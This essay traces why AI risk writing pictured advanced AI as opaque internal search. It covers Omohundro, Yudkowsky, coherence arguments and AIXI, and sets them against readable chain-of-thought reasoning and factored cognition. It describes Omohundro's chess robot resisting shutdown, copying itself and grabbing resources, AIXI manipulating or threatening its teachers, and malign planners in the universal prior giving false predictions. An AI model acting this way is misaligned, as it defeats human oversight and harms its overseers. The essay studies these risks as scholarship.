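# Why AI risk writing pictured advanced thinking as hidden search, and why reasoning in words stayed at its margin

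## What does it mean to picture an advanced mind as hidden search?

From about 2000 to 2021, much of the writing on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence pictured an advanced AI as a planner that predicts the results of many possible actions, ranks them, and takes the action with the best result. In many versions the planning happens inside the machine, and people see only its output. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to develop this picture, and a group around the researcher Evan Hubinger later applied it to neural networks. They worried that a planner able to outthink people, with a goal different from theirs, would resist correction and gather resources, because both help achieve almost any goal.

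The leading language models of 2026 look rather different from a hidden planner, at least from the outside. Before they answer a hard question, they write out their working, often at length and in ordinary language. Some researchers had proposed building AI from readable written steps years earlier, but their proposals seem to have had little effect on the arguments about danger. The extent of that effect is open to dispute, since some of the people who made those arguments also admired or funded the work on readable thoughts. Judging it requires knowing what those people claimed about the hidden planner.

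### Choosing by consequences

In this literature, *consequentialism* means choosing actions by predicting their consequences and ranking them. Yudkowsky was using the word this way by 2007. It describes how a system works, unlike the ethical theory of the same name, which judges acts by their results. People have confused the two often enough that one essay, *‘Consequentialism’ is being used to mean several different things*, sets out to separate the ethical theory from the decision theory, and both from a general habit of working out consequences explicitly.

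Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI safety, defines consequentialism by a system's reasons for acting. The system does X because it forecasts that X leads to an outcome Y that it prefers. A chess program that looks far ahead fits this definition, but only within chess. People can also link events across domains. In the entry's example, a chess move wins a game, the game wins a tournament, the prize money rents a car, and the car is driven to the supermarket for milk. An AI that could do the same would be a consequentialist about the real world, and the risk writing was about that sort of system.

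### One delivery route, planned two ways

Suppose a dispatcher has one van and three parcels, for a bakery, a clinic and a school. The van can visit them in six orders, but driving a loop backwards takes as long as driving it forwards, so there are three loops to compare. When every road is open, bakery–clinic–school takes 47 minutes, bakery–school–clinic takes 53 and clinic–bakery–school takes 60. The road between the bakery and the clinic crosses a bridge that the city shuts on three mornings in ten, and the detour adds 30 minutes.

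Give the job first to an *expected-utility maximizer*, an agent that picks the action with the highest probability-weighted value. In symbols, it picks the action a that maximizes

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, P(o | a) is the probability of an outcome given the action, and U(o) is the value the agent sets on it. If each minute on the road counts as −1, the 47-minute loop scores 0.7 × (−47) + 0.3 × (−77) = −56. The 60-minute loop scores −69 by the same sum. The loop that avoids the bridge scores −53 and wins. The planner prints "bakery, school, clinic" and nothing else.

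The program found this order by *search*, which means generating or considering candidates and selecting among them by a score. With three stops, the search is trivial. With ten, there are 3,628,800 possible orders, so a program has to choose more carefully which ones to check, but the pattern is the same.

A language model could do the same job by writing a *chain of thought*, which is step-by-step reasoning text that comes before its answer. It might write that the shortest loop takes 47 minutes but crosses the bridge, that closures raise its average to 56, and that going to the school before the clinic avoids the bridge and takes 53. The model gives the same answer as the planner, but a dispatcher who knows that the city finished repairing the bridge last week can find the line that introduces the outdated figure and correct it, which the planner's three-word output doesn't allow.

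However, the model might have chosen a loop first and written the justification afterwards. Researchers use the word *faithfulness* for how far a chain of thought reflects the computation that produced the answer. In the example, the model never mentions the 60-minute loop, and we can't tell from the text alone whether it silently ruled that loop out or never considered it.

*Factored cognition* takes the use of written steps further. It splits a hard problem into small tasks and gives each to a worker who sees little of the rest. For the van, one worker looks up the time for one stretch of road, another works out the average delay at a bridge, and another adds up a column of numbers. None of them needs to know about the van. *Factored Cognition*, the project page of Ought, a non-profit that worked on the idea from 2018, describes the workers as "individual agents who don't know the big picture".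 The workers share no memory, so they have to pass on what they find in messages, which an overseer can read.

The September 2022 tutorial version of Ought's *Factored Cognition* places this on a spectrum of ways to build machine-learning systems. In an outcome-based system, developers optimize the whole system end to end and supervise only the final results, as if the dispatcher graded the route software only on how many minutes its routes took, not on how it chose them. In a process-based system, developers break the task into parts that people understand and supervise the reasoning steps directly.

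### Three claims in one picture

"Opaque internal search" combines three claims, each of which can be true without the others. The selection claim is that the system chooses by comparing candidates. The location claim is that the comparison happens inside the system, rather than on paper, between several workers, or in whatever process produced the system. The opacity claim is that human overseers cannot read the comparison, even with full access to the system.

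Comparing candidates, working internally and being hard to read are separate properties, and ordinary machines can have some without the others. A traditional chess program compares candidate moves internally, but its programmers can print out every line of play it considered. A neural network that labels photographs is hard for anyone to read, but *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) points out that such networks do not in general search for anything. The language model in the van example compares candidates at least partly in written text.

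Arbital also describes a program that learned the video game Pong by trial and error. The program may have no model of what will happen if it moves the paddle, and may just repeat the moves that won before. Arbital calls such systems *pseudoconsequentialist*. They behave in some ways as if they planned, because an earlier process kept what worked. Natural selection produces the same effect in spiders, which need not have planned the webs that catch their prey. Such behavior differs from planning when circumstances change. A driver who takes the 47-minute loop out of habit will drive up to the closed bridge, while a planner that hears of the closure will pick another loop.

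Writers who warned about AI risk did not all make the same claims. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and guard their goals against change. In a March 2008 conference talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) said that the same pressures act on a system whether it runs on neural nets, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. He drew on economics to argue that an agent must behave *as if* it maximizes expected utility, or others can exploit it. This argument describes the agent's choices and leaves open how it makes them. Holden Karnofsky's essay *The Bayesian Mindset*, published on Cold Takes, reads the theorems behind the economic argument the same way. It says that if you don't act like someone who maximizes expected value, your decisions are inconsistent or unappealing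 in some way, but that nobody has to write the numbers down.

Omohundro's argument does not depend on the system being opaque. He said a system's first goals might be buried in an algorithm, but a system that foresaw changes to its own code would have good reason to make its goals very clear, so that its later versions would keep serving them. Even then, its owner might not be able to read those goals.

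Hubinger and colleagues define a system as an optimizer only if it searches internally for options that score well on an objective represented within it. A bottle cap keeps water in very reliably, but it isn't an optimizer because it does no such search.

Yudkowsky's view is harder to classify. In September 2021 he spent many hours in a written dialogue about what search is with Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who was more hopeful than Yudkowsky about capable systems that pursue few goals of their own. In one of Yudkowsky's attempts at a definition, roughly, one function turns inputs into results, another scores the results, and the system finds inputs whose results score high. For the van, the input is an order of stops, the result is a time on the road, and shorter times score higher. Ngo asked about a poet who writes line by line and plans only a few words ahead, yet ends up with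 a highly polished poem. He thought considering many possibilities was central to search, and this poet considers only a couple. Yudkowsky replied that planning is one way to succeed at search, and that a strong enough search is dangerous whatever the details of the planning. He suggested picturing an AI that maximizes paperclips as a malfunctioning time machine, with no mind at all, whose outputs in fact lead to more paperclips.

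A time machine contains no deliberation, whether readable or hidden. Yudkowsky here stretches the selection claim to cover any process that reliably hits a target, and the danger he describes would remain even if the other two claims were false. He did think that trained networks were opaque, and spoke of their "noninspectable vectors of floating-point numbers", but the time-machine argument does not depend on that.

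In Yudkowsky's broad sense of search, a model that writes out its thoughts is still searching, and the text at most helps an overseer catch a bad result. Under the narrower definition that Hubinger and colleagues use, it matters where the system compares options, and a system that does more of this on the page may do less of it inside. Ngo raised the related case of a system that only writes plans for people to read and carries none of them out. Yudkowsky asked what criterion the system used to select those plans, and saw no obvious gain in safety if people retyped a dangerous output by hand. This seems right about plans, but a finished plan, however long, is only the result of a search, like "bakery, school, clinic". A record of how the system arrived at the plan gives an overseer something else to check.

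The claims also arose at different times. Selection is the oldest, since it draws on the mathematical theory of choice from the 1940s. In the early 2000s Yudkowsky was already describing intelligence as working backward from an imagined outcome to the actions that would bring it about. This places the comparison of options inside a mind, but he was thinking of a mind that people would deliberately design. The location claim got its standard definition for trained networks only in 2019. Opacity became hard to ignore in the 2010s, when networks of millions of learned numbers took over much of AI research. The statement that AI risk writers assumed an opaque inner search is therefore roughly fair for the discussion around 2019 to 2021 but misleading for 2008.

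### Arguments about danger and proposals for safety

Arguments that advanced AI is dangerous are easy to confuse with proposals for building AI safely. "Consequentialism-focused risk writing" refers to the part of the first group that rests on advanced systems being consequentialist planners. Ngo's 2020 report, *AGI safety from first principles*, belongs with the arguments about danger, and Ought's project belongs with the proposals. Ngo's report starts from the concern that people might build autonomous agents much more intelligent than themselves, with goals that conflict with theirs, and its four middle sections discuss the four premises behind that concern.

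Written reasoning could be marginal in arguments that AI is dangerous and prominent in proposals for safe designs without anyone contradicting themselves. Someone who argues for the danger needs to show only that *some* system people are likely to build will be a strong planner. A readable alternative does not refute this unless it would be about as capable and developers would choose it. Someone who proposes a safe design is looking for one approach that works, and readable steps can be central to that approach.

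The two camps overlapped. Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Rohin Shah and William Saunders gave feedback on both the theory of hidden optimizers and factored cognition, according to the acknowledgements in Hubinger and colleagues' paper and on Ought's project page. Christiano and Shah also took part in later rounds of the discussion that Ngo and Yudkowsky opened on MIRI's channels. Ignorance is therefore a poor explanation for the gap, at least by the late 2010s.

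Some texts discussed both danger and design. Near its end, Arbital's entry turns to design and considers two ways to build a less consequentialist AI: an *oracle*, which only answers questions, and an *imitator*, which copies what a particular human would do. It argues that many proposals for using oracles involve asking for plans, which people then carry out. It also argues that an AI copying a human who plans must represent the planning somewhere inside itself. This second argument would also apply to the language model with the van if its text merely copies how dispatchers talk while the planning happens elsewhere. The entry describes such designs as a deeper and stranger challenge than removing the consequentialist parts, though it does not call them doomed. Experiments could partly settle how much of the planning happens outside the text, but when factored cognition began, no language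 model was good enough to test.

### From 2000 to 2026

- 2000: Marcus Hutter describes AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent with unlimited computation that considers every computable environment.
- 2008: Omohundro's paper on AI drives appears in the proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence.
- 2012: Karnofsky argues for "tool AI", software that presents its analysis to a user and takes no action of its own.
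- 2014: Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brings the risk argument to a wide public.
- 2016: AlphaGo, a program that combines neural networks with a search through future moves, beats the Go champion Lee Sedol.
- 2018: Ought presents its first results on factored cognition, a relative of Christiano's plan to make a capable system by letting an overseer consult many copies of a weaker one.
- 2019: Hubinger and colleagues introduce the word *mesa-optimizer* for a trained model that itself runs a search.
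- 2021: Ngo and Yudkowsky hold their dialogue in September, and two months later researchers publish work on *scratchpads*, text that a language model writes for its own use as intermediate working.
- 2022: Google researchers show that prompting large language models to write a chain of thought improves their answers to arithmetic and reasoning problems.
- 2024: OpenAI releases o1, a *reasoning model*, which reinforcement learning has trained to write a long chain of thought before answering.
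- 2025: Researchers from several AI companies and institutes jointly urge developers to preserve *monitorability*, an overseer's ability to detect properties of a model's behaviour by reading its chain of thought.
- 2026: The leading AI companies' flagship language models are reasoning models.

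## How did a theory of consistent choice become a picture of how a mind works?

The economic theorem behind Omohundro's argument is about the choices a consistent agent makes. By the end of 2008, he and Yudkowsky had both described AI systems that contain a model of the world and a utility function, which scores outcomes. AI researchers had an older idea of search, which they had checked by listening to people talk.

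### Search that people could hear

In 1957 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon began work on the General Problem Solver, a program that they hoped would solve problems and explain how people solve them. It compared the current situation with the goal, picked out a difference, and looked for an action that reduces differences of that kind. If it couldn't take the action yet, it made the missing condition a new goal. Newell and Simon illustrated this with a parent who wants to get a child to nursery school. The difference is one of distance, and a car reduces distance. But the car needs a new battery, a repair shop has batteries, and the parent needs a telephone to tell the shop about the problem.

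This is search in the sense of the last section, since the program considers possible steps and selects among them by how far they close the gap. Newell and Simon also tested the program as a model of human thinking. They had people work through logic problems while thinking aloud, and compared the transcripts with the program's record of its steps. In *GPS, a Program that Simulates Human Thought* (1961), they found that one student's transcript agreed with the program's record in many places, though not everywhere.

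Psychologists call such a transcript a protocol. Waterman and Newell, at Carnegie-Mellon University, later tried to automate protocol analysis. Their program, PAS-I, took what a person had said and described how that person's knowledge changed over the course of the protocol. An overseer who reads a language model's chain of thought does something similar.

Researchers also argued about how far to trust the transcripts, an early form of the worry about faithfulness. In 1980 Simon and the psychologist Anders Ericsson defended them, arguing that what people say during a task is generally better evidence of how they think than the explanations they give afterwards. Researchers in this tradition took people's words as evidence that they were searching, so they didn't treat reasoning in words as an alternative to search.

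### Inner speech in a design from 2002

Early in his career, Yudkowsky (2002) also treated thoughts as a distinct level of the mind. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* listed five levels: code, the senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. In this account, people learn and store concepts, then combine them into thoughts, which are temporary structures built for the situation at hand. His standard examples of thoughts were the sentences people say silently to themselves. A thought changes a mental image, the new image prompts another thought, and deliberation is the resulting sequence.

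Search appears in this design too. Yudkowsky divided the origin of a thought into suggesting candidates and selecting among them, and said a mind might test many candidates in parallel. He also described choosing an action by its predicted results. But he complained that classical planning programs, for which he cited Newell, were built as if one small process, the search for a subgoal, were the core of human thought. He called himself biased against looking for any single essence of intelligence.

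In the paper, Yudkowsky asked why people turn their thoughts into grammatical sentences when nobody is listening, and whether an AI would have to do the same. He thought inner speech might be a useless by-product of evolution, but he also listed functions it might have, such as putting reasoning into a form that people can examine and remember. He concluded that an AI could do without sentences if something else served every function that language serves in human thinking. Its programmers might then need to record its thoughts and translate them into a form people can understand. The AI could learn to converse in human language much later, as an ordinary skill.

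The AI described in the 2002 paper doesn't think in English, but its developers expect to be able to read its thoughts. The paper treats this briefly, as a practical matter. Yudkowsky's stronger doubts about reasoning in words came later, and they can't explain why the thought level disappeared from his work within a few years. More likely, it disappeared because he adopted a way of describing intelligence that leaves out thoughts and has much in common with the economists' theory of choice.

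### What the theorem covers

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published that theory in the 1940s, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. It deals with *lotteries*, which are options with known chances of different outcomes. For the delivery van, the loop that crosses the bridge is a lottery with a 70% chance of 47 minutes and a 30% chance of 77. The theorem assumes that an agent's preferences between lotteries meet four conditions, or axioms:

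- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B. This excludes outcomes that are infinitely better or worse than others.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it still does after someone mixes the same chance of C into both. A dispatcher who prefers the steady 53-minute loop to the gamble on the bridge should still prefer it on a day when there is a one-in-ten chance that the customers cancel the whole run.

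If the preferences meet all four conditions, there is a utility function U such that the agent prefers lottery L to lottery M exactly when

Σ p(o) × U(o) > Σ q(o) × U(o),

where p(o) and q(o) are the chances of outcome o under L and M. Only the zero point and the unit of U are arbitrary, as with temperature scales. Later economists and statisticians extended the result to cases where the agent supplies its own probabilities, and Omohundro used a version of this kind.

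The usual argument for accepting the conditions is the *money pump*. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay one cent to swap what they have for something they prefer. They start with A. A trader offers them C for A, then B for C, then A for B, and they pay a cent each time. They now hold A again and have lost three cents, and the trader can repeat the cycle. In Omohundro's version, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive around in circles and never end up better off.

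Three machines could all choose the steady loop over the bridge and be equally consistent in their other choices. One calculates the averages, another looks up each pair of options in a table someone filled in beforehand, and the third writes out its comparison in English. The theorem applies to all three because its conditions concern only preferences between lotteries. Each machine has a utility function in the sense that a mathematician could work one out from its choices, but the function needn't appear anywhere inside the machine.

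### From "as if" to inside

Hutter defined AIXI to perform the calculation, but Omohundro tried to show that other systems would acquire something like it. He began with competitors, who profit by finding an agent's inconsistencies and taking its money, and with natural selection, which does something similar between species. Both correct only the faults that a competitor is currently exploiting. He argued that an AI able to rewrite itself could look for every possible weakness in its own design, and would have reason to remove those that didn't take too many resources to fix.

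The same rewriting gives the AI a reason to make its goals clear. In Omohundro's example, an agent that loves books but hasn't made its goals clear might pick up the goal of burning them from a chance mutation or an arsonist's suggestion. Omohundro predicts in his abstract that self-improving systems will "clarify their goals and represent them as economic utility functions."

By this stage the utility function is a physical object in the machine. In his talk, Omohundro described a few odd cases in which an AI might have reason to alter its own utility function, and all of them depend on this. If the function took up a lot of memory, for example, the AI might delete the parts it never expected to need. It might also add a desire for revenge and show the new function to an opponent as a deterrent. Neither change would make sense if the function existed only in an economist's description of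 the AI's behavior.

Omohundro gave a separate argument for an explicit utility function rather than simply misreading the theorem. His argument adds premises that the theorem doesn't supply: the system can rewrite itself, it foresees the effects of doing so, and the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. *AI prediction case study 5*, an analysis of his paper posted on the forum LessWrong, points out that the theorem doesn't directly imply that an AI will be driven to become an expected-utility maximizer, and Omohundro himself accepted that real agents can be only approximately rational. The premises look plausible for the kind of machine he had in mind, one that people have designed to redesign itself, but they are much less obvious for a program whose developers do all the rewriting.

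Omohundro's conclusions about dangerous behavior don't require a theorem or a utility function. His standard example was a chess-playing robot that would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and take resources, because all of these lead to more chess. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) reduces the case for self-protection to the argument that if your goal is to play good chess, and you can't play once someone turns you off, you should try to stop them. He reported that his nine-year-old nephew could follow it. The argument applies to any system that pursues a goal, predicts that a shutdown would defeat it and acts on the prediction. That includes a robot that reasons in written English, though its owner would have a better chance of noticing the reasoning in time to intervene.

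### Steering the future

Yudkowsky reached a similar picture by a different route. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he recalled how he outgrew his 2002 paper. A reader named Emil Gilliam had remarked that Yudkowsky's view of AI looked much like his account of the human mind. Yudkowsky replied that a completely alien design would be too hard for people to build. He changed his mind while writing a science-fiction story about a device that brings about a chosen outcome through a physical effect across time, without thinking. The device resembles the time machine he described to Ngo in 2021.

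He asked what human intelligence, natural selection and the imaginary device had in common. He answered that each "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible," and he called anything that does this an *optimization process*.

Natural selection has no concepts, thoughts or inner speech, so a definition that covers it has to leave them out. At this level of description, Yudkowsky could omit his earlier account of deliberation without refuting it. But the same essay soon reintroduces a mechanism, which takes in sensory information and sends out instructions, using a model that links possible actions to possible outcomes and a utility function over those outcomes. Neither natural selection nor the story's device contains such a model, so the essay illustrates its definition with a planner, a much narrower kind of system than the definition covers.

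Before this change, he hadn't been sure that a superintelligence could turn everything within its reach into paperclips. Once he pictured the utility function as a separate part, he concluded that someone could replace it and the machine would pursue the new goal instead. This seems to follow for a machine built that way, but other designs might not let anyone swap the goal so easily.

In the essay's comments, a reader called Roko objected that his own mind didn't implement a process like the one Yudkowsky described, and that a formalism's simplicity was no reason to model an AI on it. Another reader said that expected-utility theory, like everyday talk about beliefs and wants, breaks down when you need to understand an agent's inner workings. Someone replied that this was like complaining that microeconomics breaks down at the level of cells. That is a fair defense of the theory, but the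 person making it conceded the point about inner workings. Yudkowsky himself wrote that he did not regard humans as expected-utility maximizers.

### Counting results in bits

A month later, in October 2008, Yudkowsky proposed a way to measure optimization. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts from a ranking of outcomes by preference and a way of counting them. Count the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the process achieved, and compare that number with the total:

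bits = log₂(all outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the one achieved).

A result in the best 1 of 1,024 is worth 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and a result in the best one in a million is worth about 20. The van has three possible loops, so the best one is worth log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. With ten stops there are 1,814,400 loops, again counting each loop and its reverse as one, and the best is worth almost 21 bits.

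The score depends only on which loop the van drives. A planner that compared every loop, a driver who took the best one out of habit and a language model that wrote two pages about bridges would all get the same 1.6 bits for the same loop. Yudkowsky wanted a measure that ignores the steps. In another of his examples, a friend drives him to the airport in a city he doesn't know, and he can predict that they will arrive without being able to predict any of the turns. This is a useful way to think about an opponent who plays chess better than you do, but an overseer who wants to know how a machine reached its answer can't learn that from the score.

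Yudkowsky acknowledges part of the difficulty in the essay. He mentions a program that plays provably correct checkers from the standard starting position. By one line of argument, checkers then requires no optimization at all, since the program runs as automatically as water flows downhill. He suggests that what impresses us about a solution must be something more complicated than optimization power. He also notes that one kind of search can get stuck on a problem that another solves at once. Comparing them would require looking at how each one works.

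The number also depends on a baseline. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later review of such proposals, includes a default distribution, which can represent what would happen if the agent did nothing. If drivers without a planner already take the best loop half the time, a planner that chooses it adds only 1 bit.

### Does consistency imply a goal?

In 2018 Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, published the best-known objection to this use of the theory, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*. Coherence arguments, such as the money pump, are arguments that an agent should maximize expected utility because inconsistent choices can leave it worse off. Shah pointed out that a utility function can score complete histories of the world, including everything the agent does in them. Any behavior therefore maximizes a utility function that gives 1 to every history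 in which the agent behaves that way and 0 to the rest. One of his examples was a robot that constantly twitches. It fits the theory as well as any planner does, though nobody would expect it to gather resources or resist being shut down.

Yudkowsky's readers had come close to this ten years earlier, in the comments on his essay about the optimization process. Roko described a program that alternates between outputting A and B forever, and said it maximizes no utility function. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, asked why a utility function couldn't give 1 to alternating between A and B and 0 to everything else. Roko answered that he had meant functions that score the state of the world at a single moment. If they can score whole histories, he said, every agent is trivially a utility maximizer.

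His restriction would give the theory definite implications, but it excludes too much. Another commenter observed that Omohundro's paper also uses whole histories, and that even someone who values only pleasure couldn't rate a single instant, because pleasure takes time. The theorem doesn't specify what advanced systems will care about, so predicting dangerous behavior requires a further assumption, one broader than single moments but narrower than every conceivable history.

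In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson raised a similar concern, that any behavior might count as optimizing some preferences unless we first narrow down which preferences are likely. Yudkowsky replied that we have grounds for calling something an optimizer when our beliefs about its preferences let us predict what it will do. This test deals fairly well with the twitching robot, because we would have to know how it twitches before we could write down its utility function. But the test relies on evidence about a particular system, so it can't show in advance that advanced AI will pass.

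Philosophers have since examined the argument more formally. Adam Bales's *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2023) reconstructs the argument that advanced AI will avoid exploitation and must therefore act as if it maximizes expected utility. He argues that it fails, though he thinks the way it fails is instructive for modelling such systems. The money pump suggests one weakness, since someone with circular preferences who foresees all three trades can refuse the first and lose nothing while keeping those preferences. David Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) criticizes a related group of mathematical results meant to show that artificial agents will tend to seek power.

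I think the best reply to these objections appeals to how people make AI instead of trying to derive goals from the theorem. Developers train systems on tasks and keep the versions that succeed. Customers pay for software that finds good routes or wins cases, not for robots that twitch. If the tasks become long and varied enough, the most successful systems may be those that steer toward outcomes across many situations, and such systems could have the drives that Omohundro described. On this view, the twitching robot makes a valid point about the mathematics but is weak evidence about what companies will build.

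I find this argument more convincing than the one from money pumps. But it is a prediction about training and markets, so its strength depends on what developers reward. Omohundro's remark about competitors also applies here, since this kind of pressure corrects only the failures that somebody penalizes. A system trained to plan delivery routes need not plan anything else. Training on results also does not determine where the planning happens. Developers who select for results will keep written reasoning if it improves the system's performance, or silent planning if that works better.

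## What did AIXI leave out about thinking?

Nothing in the definition of AIXI, the ideal agent that Marcus Hutter first described in 2000, corresponds to a train of thought. AIXI takes selection by results about as far as it can go. It ranks actions only by the reward they are likely to bring, and it judges theories about its surroundings only by how short they are and whether they reproduce what has happened so far. Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer could finish the calculation, but it gave researchers an exact definition of a perfect planner. People who wrote about advanced AI often used it as a reference point.

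### One line of mathematics

AIXI deals with its environment in cycles. In each cycle it takes an action a, then receives an observation o and a reward r, which is a number. In slightly simplified notation, Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, defines its action in cycle k as

next action = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖ, rₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘ, rₘ) (rₖ + … + rₘ) × Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q)).

The symbols directly after each max or Σ show what it ranges over, and "arg max" means the action that gives the highest value. The formula is easiest to read from right to left.

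- The mixture: each q is a computer program that takes in actions and puts out observations and rewards, so it amounts to a complete theory of the environment. The sum includes only programs that reproduce everything AIXI has seen and then go on to produce the future under consideration. A program of ℓ(q) bits has the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), so every extra bit halves it. This is a version of Occam's razor, the rule that favors simpler explanations.
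- The rewards: rₖ + … + rₘ is the total reward in that future.
- The alternation: each Σ averages over what the environment might do next, and each max picks the best action given what has happened up to that point.
- The horizon: m is the last cycle whose reward counts. Hutter considered the choice of m the only significant arbitrary element in the model. The weights also depend on the programming language, but he thought this mattered little.

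Suppose two programs fit everything observed so far, one 3 bits long and the other 5. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, or 0.8 and 0.2 when rescaled to sum to 1. Action a gives a reward of 1 under the first program and nothing under the second, while action b gives 5 under the second and nothing under the first. With one cycle left, the expected reward is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for a and 0.2 × 5 = 1.0 for b, so AIXI picks b, although it will probably get nothing.

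With two cycles left, AIXI also starts with b. If b pays 5, AIXI must be in the second environment, so it repeats b for a total of 10. If b pays nothing, the 5-bit program has made a false prediction and drops out of the sum, so AIXI switches to a and ends with 1. The average is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8. An agent that had to fix both actions in advance would average at most 2.0, by choosing b twice. The difference comes from the alternation, which lets AIXI plan for what it will learn later.

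The formula doesn't distinguish between reward that AIXI earns by doing its task and reward it gets by pressuring whoever gives it out. Hutter wrote that sufficiently intelligent agents might manipulate or threaten their human teachers, and added that this problem was not specific to AIXI. The concern about planners in AI risk writing is much the same, and AIXI made it possible to state that concern precisely.

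### Deliberation without time

A person would work through the two-cycle example in some order, and might write down 2.8 before moving on to the other action. AIXI has no such order, because its formula only assigns an action to every possible history. The formula's only unit of time is a cycle of action and response. Any work needed to evaluate it happens between one cycle and the next, so the formula doesn't describe that work.

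Hutter's example of an encrypted message shows how much AIXI leaves out by ignoring computation time. Reading the message without the private key requires finding the prime factors of a very large number, which can take impractically long. But a program that does this by brute force is short, and AIXI penalizes programs for their length and not their running time, so decryption is easy for AIXI. Hutter wrote that "we are not talking about computation time", only about how few cycles the agent needs in order to learn.

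AIXI can still make mistakes, but only because it lacks information. In another of Hutter's examples, the first action leads either to a heaven where every later reward is 1 or to a hell where every later reward is 0, and the agent has no way to know beforehand which action leads where. No agent can do well both in this environment and in one where the two outcomes are swapped, however long it thinks.

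Written steps are useful to a reasoner that can't do everything at once. A dispatcher who works out the average delay at the bridge writes it down to avoid working it out again. AIXI remembers its whole history and weighs every program that fits it, so it would learn nothing from a note to itself. Someone who takes AIXI as the model of advanced intelligence will see little reason for an advanced AI to write out its thoughts, and may think only weaker minds need to. That is probably part of why written reasoning seemed unimportant, though it's hard to say how large a part.

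Hutter called AIXI's incomputability its major drawback, and he didn't claim that real machines could do without intermediate work. AIXI itself is a limiting case with no work tape. In his general model, the agent and the environment are two machines that exchange symbols, and each has a work tape that the other can't read, where he joked that it keeps its "secrets". The model hides the agent's tape only from the environment, and an engineer with full access to a real machine could still read it.

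### Where the search goes when computation costs something

In the same article, Hutter constructed AIXItl, a version with a limit t on computing time per cycle and a limit l on program length. Before its first action, AIXItl generates every possible string of some fixed length and checks which are valid proofs that a particular program never forecasts a higher future reward for itself than the mixture supports. It keeps the programs with such proofs, except any longer than l. In every cycle it runs all of them, and each outputs an action and a reward forecast. If a program exceeds the time limit, its forecast is set to zero. AIXItl then takes the action with the highest forecast.

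This takes about 2^l × t steps per cycle. Even if l is only 100 bits, there are around 10³⁰ programs to run, and the initial search through proofs takes far longer. Hutter compared the idea to monkeys at typewriters.

AIXI searches through actions and possible futures, whereas AIXItl searches through proofs once and then through programs in every cycle. The winning program might plan far ahead or follow a list of good habits, and AIXItl ranks the two equally if their forecasts are equal. Unlike AIXI, AIXItl also produces text that a person could read, in the form of formal proofs. Each statement in a proof is an axiom or follows from earlier ones, so a logician could check it line by line. But the proof establishes only that the program's forecasts are never too high, and doesn't explain why the program chooses one action over another.

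Hutter thought this procedure captured one aspect of human thinking, in which people consider several responses, estimate the consequences of each and choose the best. He also doubted that, beyond a certain complexity, a system could produce good outputs entirely separately from some process of justifying them, although the justification might not translate into a usable forecast. If he was right, a capable system has something like reasons for its outputs, and the difficulty is putting them in a form someone else can check. He mentioned this as a limitation of AIXItl and didn't develop it into a way of supervising machines.

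AIXItl is still far too slow to be practical. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng, Hutter and colleagues (2009) built what they describe as the first computationally feasible approximation of AIXI. They split Hutter's formula into planning (the alternation of max and Σ) and learning (the mixture of programs), and replaced each with a method that needs less computation.

With 4 actions, 10 possible responses and 10 cycles to look ahead, a full search would have to cover 40¹⁰ paths, or about ten quadrillion. Veness and colleagues' program samples them using *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of possible futures in memory. The program follows promising branches to the edge of the tree, adds a new node there, and simulates the remaining cycles, usually with random actions. It then uses the total reward to update the average at each node along the path. Most simulations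 go to actions that have done well so far, with a bonus for those rarely tried. When time runs out, the program takes the action that looks best.

For learning, Veness and colleagues replaced AIXI's set of all programs with a much smaller set of models that predict the next bit from the last few. For example, a model might give a 30% chance that the next bit is 1 when the last two were 1 and then 0. Larger models get less weight, which preserves some of AIXI's preference for simplicity. They reported encouraging results in a variety of environments with chance and hidden information.

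Thinking takes time in this program, and it leaves a trace. The search happens inside the machine, but a programmer can print out the tree, as with a traditional chess program. Each node holds a count of visits and an estimate of future reward. An overseer could see that the program prefers one action because the simulated futures after it went better, but would have to work out why. The simplest version of the program also clears the tree before each new decision. The program can think more only by simulating more futures. It has no procedure for dividing a problem into parts or for setting down a half-finished argument and returning to it later.

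### Other planners in the mixture

The weights 2^(−ℓ(q)) define the *universal prior*, also called the Solomonoff prior after Ray Solomonoff, who developed it in the 1960s to predict sequences. In 2016 Paul Christiano, who also proposed amplification, argued that this prior may be full of reasoners with their own goals.

Suppose someone uses the universal prior to predict the data from a camera and bases important decisions on the predictions. One program that fits the data describes the laws of physics and then specifies where this camera is and how it records. The second part takes many bits, because the camera is an arbitrary object in a very large universe. Another program describes a different universe with very simple laws and runs it until intelligent life appears. This program may be short, because the prior doesn't penalize long running times. The inhabitants of that universe might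 realize that someone elsewhere could be consulting the universal prior, and arrange for their universe to output the same data as the camera. Their program then stays in the mixture while programs that make false predictions drop out. When an important decision comes up, they can supply a false prediction that serves their own ends.

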